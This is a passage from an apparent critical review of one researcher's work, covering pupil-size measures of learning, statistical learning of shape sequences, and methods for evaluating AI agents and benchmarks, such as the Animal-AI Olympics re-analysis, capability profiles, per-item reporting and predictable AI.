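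The first data set came from the first phase of the 2023 experiment and included 24 of the 30 participants. The other six had no responses in at least one of the conditions being compared. The new analysis left out the second phase because the ideal learner could not handle the change of rule. It therefore covers learning within a fixed structure and cannot show what happened when the structure changed.

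For the second data set, 47 people first watched letters on green backgrounds and responded to oddities such as a number or a different colour. Each letter had its own shade of green, which appeared with it 33, 50 or 84 per cent of the time. In 250 trials, participants then judged whether a letter and a shade belonged together and heard a sound indicating whether they were right. They answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time.

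Higher information gain was linked to a smaller pupil response about one second after feedback in the shapes task, contrary to Zénon's proposal, but to a larger one in the letters task. Surprise was linked to larger responses only in the shapes task.

Colizoli and colleagues first suggested that the direction depended on whether average uncertainty rose or fell during the task. Reviewers pointed out that the tasks differed in many other ways. In their published reply, they withdrew the suggestion and added that ongoing experiments in their laboratory already contradicted it. The difference may have a more mundane explanation, since the feedback was a picture in one task and a sound in the other, and pupils tend to narrow briefly at a new image and widen at a sound.

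Another reviewer complained that the first draft confused prediction error with information gain. In the example of the friend who is late, the error was six minutes but the estimate moved by only one. The authors corrected the wording and argued that the two should still rise and fall together, because the brain weights errors by their precision. The same reviewer asked them to check the ideal learner against people's choices. They replied that the model tracks four events in the shapes task while participants had only two buttons. This reason is unconvincing, because the four probabilities imply which tilt is more likely after each shape.

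These results largely support Friston's doubt. Pupil size carries information about learning, and one finding resembles a prediction error signal. In the shapes task, wrong predictions produced wider pupils than correct ones two and a half to three seconds after the feedback, but only on the rare pairings. One reviewer warned that such late effects are small and could be noise. And if the relation between pupil size and information gain can change direction between tasks, a researcher cannot tell from the pupil alone whether someone is learning more or less.

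The measure used in 2023 may still have some value. It averaged pupil size from one to two seconds after the pattern tilted, when pupil size was still linked to surprise but its link to information gain had mostly faded. The ideal learner's surprise at the common pairings falls from 2 bits to about 1.3 during the task, so a shrinking response could still be a sign of learning, though for a different reason from the one in the article.

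### Pairs, chunks and reaction times

A further experiment avoids some of these difficulties by comparing people's behaviour with several explicit models. In *The Role of Structural Input Features in Statistical Learning* (2025), Rutar, de Wolff and Kwisthout studied how people pick up regularities in a stream of shapes. An internal grant from the Donders Institute paid for the work, so it belongs to Rutar's Nijmegen research rather than to the project in Koper.

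Psychologists have proposed two main mechanisms for this kind of learning. People might track transitional probabilities, the chance that one item follows another, as "u" nearly always follows "q" in English. Or they might use chunking, storing a frequent group such as "the" as a single unit without tracking the links inside it. The authors asked whether which mechanism people use depends on the structure of the material.

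The researchers analysed data from 44 of 48 participants, who pressed a key to move from one coloured shape to the next. The shapes came in groups of three, and the researchers told participants to look for patterns. Each group followed one of three kinds of rule, mixed at random, and each participant saw 88 groups of each kind.

The authors compared reaction times with five Bayesian models. One stored whole groups as chunks, and one learned only the links between neighbouring shapes. A "connected" model predicted the third shape from both earlier ones, a "disconnected" model predicted it from the first shape alone, and a hybrid treated the first two shapes as a chunk that predicted the third. A sixth, baseline model learned nothing. They assumed that people respond more slowly to shapes that are harder to predict, and calculated how probable each model was given each person's reaction times.

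| Rule | Best-fitting models (average probability) |
|---|---|
| All links uncertain, and only the first two shapes together predict the third | Baseline (0.51), disconnected (0.45) |
| One link certain, and no need to combine shapes | Disconnected (0.58) |
| All links uncertain, and no need to combine shapes | Connected (0.70) |

Neither of the two standard mechanisms fitted best for any rule. The authors conclude that the structure of the input influences how people learn it. The contrast between the last two rows supports this, but the authors varied several features at once, so they cannot say which one mattered. On the hardest rule, the model that learns nothing fitted best. The authors attribute this to fatigue and boredom near the end, and think people never learned the combined rule. Participants got faster over time on all three rules, but practice at pressing the key could also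 explain that.

The connected model and the hybrid both predict the third shape from the first two in combination, and differ only in how they learn the first two. A better fit for one of them is therefore weak evidence about which mechanism people use.

The most interesting result for the theory of structure learning came from the rule with one certain link. Between about trials 20 and 35 the connected model fitted best, and later the disconnected model fitted better. The authors suggest that people first learned all the links and then wrongly dropped the one between the second and third shapes. That would be removing a connection, one of the ten changes in the 2022 theory. But the best-fitting model could also have changed because more data had accumulated, without any participant revising a model. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to compare the fixed models with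 one that can drop a link partway through.

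## Tests of artificial agents and of AI benchmarks

In *Not a Number*, Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022) show how heavily an average score depends on the choice of test items. In their example, an agent passes 50 of 100 navigation trials. If a researcher adds 1,000 easy trials, with the reward directly in front of the agent, and the agent passes them all, its score rises from 50 per cent to about 95 per cent (1,050 out of 1,100), although it navigates no better than before. Rutar is the third of the paper's six authors, and most of her later work on AI shares its approach.

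The paper recommends measuring capability, meaning what a system can do at a given level of difficulty. This requires evaluators to record instance features, the properties of each test item that may explain success or failure on it. Some features, such as the distance to a reward, should make an item harder, while others, such as the reward's colour, should make no difference. If a feature that should make no difference does affect performance, the system is less robust than its score suggests.

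### Re-analysing the Animal-AI Olympics

The team tried this on results from the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition held in the Animal-AI Environment. The agent in this simulated arena is a sphere that can only move forwards or backwards and turn left or right (Beyret et al., 2019, *The Animal-AI Environment*). It receives an image of its surroundings, its own velocity and a points total that falls over time. Competitors knew that the tasks would be ones that animals can solve, but did not see them until the competition was over.

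Burnell and colleagues compared the results of 68 agents on 99 of the simplest tasks, in which the agent has to reach a reward in an open arena. They left out the harder tasks because the agents did badly on them. Most of the agents had learned by trial and error, using neural networks.

They expected success to depend on the reward's size, its distance and whether it was in front of the agent or behind it, but not on its colour or whether it was to the left or right. On average they were right, but the effects were small. The correlation with success was −0.20 for distance, −0.19 for being behind the agent and −0.13 for smaller size, compared with −0.08 for colour and 0.02 for left or right. Rewards behind the agent also tended to be further away (a correlation of 0.66), so these results can't cleanly separate the effect of distance from the effect of being behind the agent.

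For each agent, the authors then drew a grid with reward size on one axis and distance on the other, and coloured each cell by the agent's success rate. Two agents, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar averages but very different grids. Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close, while Sparklemotion's successes and failures were scattered across the grid. The authors suggest that Juohmaru may be the better choice in practice, because a user would know when to rely on it.

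Sparklemotion was less erratic than this grid suggests. Another grid showed that it did much better with rewards on one side than on the other (the left according to the main text, the right according to the appendix). Its failures look random partly because the first grid leaves out which side the reward was on, which the authors had expected to be irrelevant.

The grids also provide a different overall score, the average of the success rates in all cells with at least one trial. Suppose the 100 trials in the opening example fall equally into four cells, and the agent passes 25, 15, 8 and 2 of them. The success rates are 100, 60, 32 and 8 per cent, which average 50. If the 1,000 easy trials belong in the first cell, its rate stays at 100 per cent and the average stays at 50. But if they are easier than anything tested before and need a fifth cell, the average rises to 60. The new score is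 therefore much less sensitive to the choice of items, but it still depends on that choice unless the original test covers the full range of difficulty.

Across the 68 agents, the new score had a correlation of 0.96 with the ordinary success rate, so it would have changed the ranking very little. The new score would matter more if the mix of tasks changed. The grids are more useful for showing where an agent fails, but they rest on few trials. Most rewards were 20 to 35 units away, and none were 5 to 10 or 45 to 50 units away. If 99 trials are spread over 25 cells, each cell has about four. An agent that succeeds half the time everywhere would then, by chance, pass all four trials or fail all four in about one cell in eight, and the grid would show strengths and weaknesses that don't exist.

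A stronger argument for the method is that it improves predictions. The researchers set aside a quarter of the results and tried to predict them from the rest. Predictions based on each agent's average were wrong 33.6 per cent of the time. A decision tree given the agent's identity, the size and distance of the reward, and whether it was in front or behind was wrong 20.6 per cent of the time. Giving it all the features reduced the error only slightly, to 19.7 per cent. But the held-out results came from the same competition, so they show that the features help predict results on familiar kinds of task, not whether they would help with new ones.

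### Estimating capabilities from results

Most tasks need several abilities at once, so a failure doesn't show which one was missing. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, give the example of an agent that has to find a reward behind one of three walls. It must understand that the hidden reward still exists, remember which wall it is behind, and get there. Rutar is one of the paper's six authors.

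Suppose the agent is equally likely to have or lack each of these three abilities, independently of the others, and succeeds only if it has all three. There are eight possible combinations, and a failure rules out one of them. The agent lacks object permanence in four of the remaining seven, so the probability that it lacks this ability is 4/7, or about 57 per cent. If other tests show that its memory and navigation are good, only one combination remains, and the agent must lack object permanence. The authors call this triangulation.

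In practice, abilities come in degrees and agents sometimes fail by accident. The authors therefore build what they call a measurement layout, a network that links the demands of each task and the abilities of an agent to its chance of success. For the simple tasks from the Animal-AI Olympics, it works roughly like this:

navigation = logistic(navigation ability − distance − penalty if behind + effect of side)

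vision = logistic(visual ability − smallness of reward)

chance of success = navigation × vision, adjusted for noise.

The logistic function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 when ability matches demand, 0.88 when ability is two units higher and 0.12 when it is two units lower. The model multiplies the values for vision and navigation because neither ability can make up for the other. An agent two units above the demands on both has a 78 per cent chance of success before the adjustment for noise. If its vision is two units too low instead, its chance falls to about 10 per cent, even if it navigates well.

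A computer then runs the calculation backwards. It starts with a wide range of possible abilities and gives more weight to those that would make the agent's actual results probable. This produces a "cognitive profile" of the agent's abilities, biases (such as a preference for turning left) and reliability. Researchers can then run the calculation forwards from the profile to predict how the agent will do on a new task.

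Psychologists estimate ability from test results with methods such as item response theory, which also underlies many school tests. But these methods usually estimate difficulty from how a whole population performs, so an agent's estimated ability can change when other agents join the comparison. This is a problem in AI, where new systems appear often. A measurement layout derives difficulty from features of the task, such as the distance to the reward, and needs results from only one agent.

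Burden and colleagues applied the layout to 68 competing agents and 69 tasks. The weakest agent, which passed 4 per cent of the tasks, had abilities close to zero, and the strongest, which passed 99 per cent, reached the top of both scales. For these two agents, the profile adds little to the average score. Some agents between these extremes were clearly better at navigation than at vision, or the reverse. The scales go only as high as the hardest tasks, so an agent at the top could be far better than its profile shows.

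The method depends on the researchers choosing the right network. If they had left out the preference for one side, the computer would have attributed the resulting failures to noise or poor navigation. In the terms of Rutar's work on human learning, the computer learns the parameters, but people have to supply the structure. The researchers knew nothing about how the competitors had designed their agents, so they could not check the profiles against how the agents worked. They also tried the method on 30 synthetic agents and a set of tests for object permanence.

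### Affordances and objects

Rutar led two papers that apply this approach to the understanding of objects. One concerns affordances, the actions that an object or a place makes possible for a particular agent. A thirsty person can drink from a full cup, but a spider could drown in it. An evaluator can't test for affordances just by asking a system to name the objects in a picture, because affordances also depend on the system's body and abilities.

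*General interaction battery* (Rutar, Markelius and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of affordance tests called GIBSONA, presumably after James Gibson, the psychologist who developed the theory of affordances. The tests take place in the Animal-AI Environment, where agents learn by acting. The team trained several reinforcement learning agents there and generated many variations of each task with a program.

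Affordance tests of artificial agents have a problem that animal experiments mostly avoid. A crow can already push things and walk around them when it arrives at the laboratory. Beyret and colleagues point out that an artificial agent may be unable to do either, so they provide a separate arena for practice. If an agent without this practice ignores a movable box, it might not see that pushing the box would help, or it might never have learned to push. A good set of tests has to distinguish between these explanations, which is the same problem that triangulation addresses.

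In the other paper, a review titled *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*, Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025) ask what it takes for an agent to have a sense of objecthood, which is a grasp of what counts as an object, how objects behave and what can be done with them. They take one core capability from each of three traditions in the study of vision.

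According to Gestalt psychology, people tend to group parts of an image into a whole if the parts are close together, look alike or form a closed outline. The review calls this capability perceptual grouping and also includes depth cues, such as the way nearby objects seem to move faster than distant ones when the viewer moves.

The concept of behavioural grouping, the ability to recognise objects by how they behave, comes from developmental psychology. Young infants expect an object to keep its shape and move as a connected whole. By their first birthday, they also expect it to fall without support. When three-month-olds see the two ends of a partly hidden object move together, they treat it as a single object, even if the ends differ in colour and texture. Adults also use colour and texture to decide where one object ends and another begins. The authors suggest that infants first build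 a rough model of objects from movement and add finer visual detail later, but say that nobody has tested this idea. The idea resembles Rutar's earlier proposal that children learn how specific their predictions should be.

The third capability, identifying affordances, comes from the enactive tradition, which treats perception as a form of action. In one experiment, people pressed a left or right button to say whether an object was upright or upside down. They responded faster when the object's handle pointed towards the hand they had to use, although the handle was irrelevant to the question. The paper takes such results as evidence that seeing an object involves preparing to use it. The experiment shows that the handle affects the response, but not that people need to think about grasping an object to see it.

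According to the review, AI benchmarks usually test these capabilities one at a time. MONet, a system from 2019, divides pictures of simple scenes into objects, but its tests do not measure whether it can predict what the objects will do next. Flamingo, a 2022 model that combines images and text, can connect an object with its uses but cannot handle it. The Physion benchmark tests whether models can predict if objects will collide or fall, but some of the models tested receive the objects' positions directly from the simulator. The review's objection is that supplying this information does the hard part of the task for the model.

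Physion's results support the objection. Models that received the simulator's data did better than models that had to work from images, so finding the objects is part of the difficulty. For most of the other benchmarks, the argument is based on the tests' design. It shows that a system could pass them without combining the three capabilities, but not that any particular system fails to combine them. The review sometimes goes further and concludes that AI systems lack integration, but the tests can't show this if they can't detect a lack of integration.

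The authors recommend a 2024 experiment by Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues as a better example. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, language models controlled an agent in the Animal-AI Environment. The models received images and text and wrote short action plans. To reach a reward, a model had to pick out the objects, predict their behaviour and work out how to use them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro attempted 40 tasks that children aged six to ten had also done. The models completed some of the simpler tasks, but did much worse as the tasks became more complex and could not compete with the children on the hard ones.

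These results are for three models from 2024. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the comparison with children is weak evidence of what AI can do at the end of 2026. The same is true of the review's remark that AI still struggles with the kind of flexible judgement people use when shopping for groceries. The review's criticism of the benchmarks is less dated, because a test that supplies half of the answer does so for any model.

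A task that needs all three capabilities would also need to come with separate tests of each. Without them, an evaluator couldn't tell which capability a failing model lacked, as with the agent that could not find the reward behind the wall. If a model passed every separate test but failed the combined task, that would be much better evidence of poor integration than the evidence in the review.

### Reporting results and predicting failures

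Analyses like these are possible only if researchers publish the result for every test item. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argue for this practice in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a policy article in *Science*. Rutar is the seventh of its 16 authors, who also include researchers from Google, DeepMind, Harvard and MIT.

Their main example is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90 per cent accuracy. It misclassified 34.5 per cent of darker-skinned women but only 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. The overall accuracy figure did not show this difference, and testing only on lighter-skinned faces would have raised the figure without improving the system.

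The article recommends that researchers break down results by features that may affect performance, design benchmarks that vary those features systematically, and publish the result for each item along with the information needed to interpret it. It cites an analysis which found that only 4 per cent of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. The article calls this analysis recent, although it dates from 2018, five years earlier.

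Labelling every item takes work, and the more ways researchers divide up their data, the more likely they are to find a difference that is only chance. The authors advise choosing the important features in advance and correcting for the number of comparisons. They accept that privacy sometimes prevents publication. Developers may also train later models on published test items, deliberately or by accident, and so make the test useless, but the authors don't discuss this problem.

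In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a later post on a Canadian government website, members of an international network of government evaluators recommend giving readers enough information to understand a result and use it responsibly. Researchers have also begun to collect evaluation results in shared formats, but many proposals for better reporting still lack the tools to make them practical.

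*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), also listed among Rutar's publications in a computer science database, connects evaluation most directly with AI safety. It argues that people should be able to anticipate where an AI system will work or fail before they use it. It describes six self-driving cars, each with an expected success rate of 62.5 per cent. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is and another's on fog, while the failures of two others follow no simple pattern.

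If a car completes every trip on straight roads, which make up 62.5 per cent of all trips, and fails on every winding one, its owner can use it on straight roads and take the train otherwise. A car that fails at random can have the same average success rate, but every trip in it carries a 37.5 per cent risk of failure, so only the first car is safe to use. The paper proposes building a second system to predict failures, so that an operator can refuse a task when the estimated risk is too high. On this view, control and alignment also depend on prediction, since nobody can oversee a system effectively, or know whether it will serve its user's interests, without some idea of what it will do.

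The body of the paper claims that the more predictable system is better if all else is equal, and that developers should look for the best balance between predictability and performance. This is more defensible than the abstract's claim that predictability should take priority over performance, which can't be right if taken literally, because a car that always crashes is perfectly predictable. A harder problem is that the second system also has to learn from past cases. If a car meets conditions unlike any in its tests, the prediction of its failure may be wrong for the same reason that the car fails. The proposal works best where conditions vary in known ways, as in the Animal-AI tasks, and is least certain to work in the unfamiliar situations that most worry safety researchers.

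Both papers state the shared position of a large group, so they don't show how much weight Rutar herself gives to the risks of AI. She does not appear to have given a talk or interview on the subject. Her profile for St John's College comes closest to a statement of her own, but it discusses the difficulty of assessing what AI can do, not its dangers.
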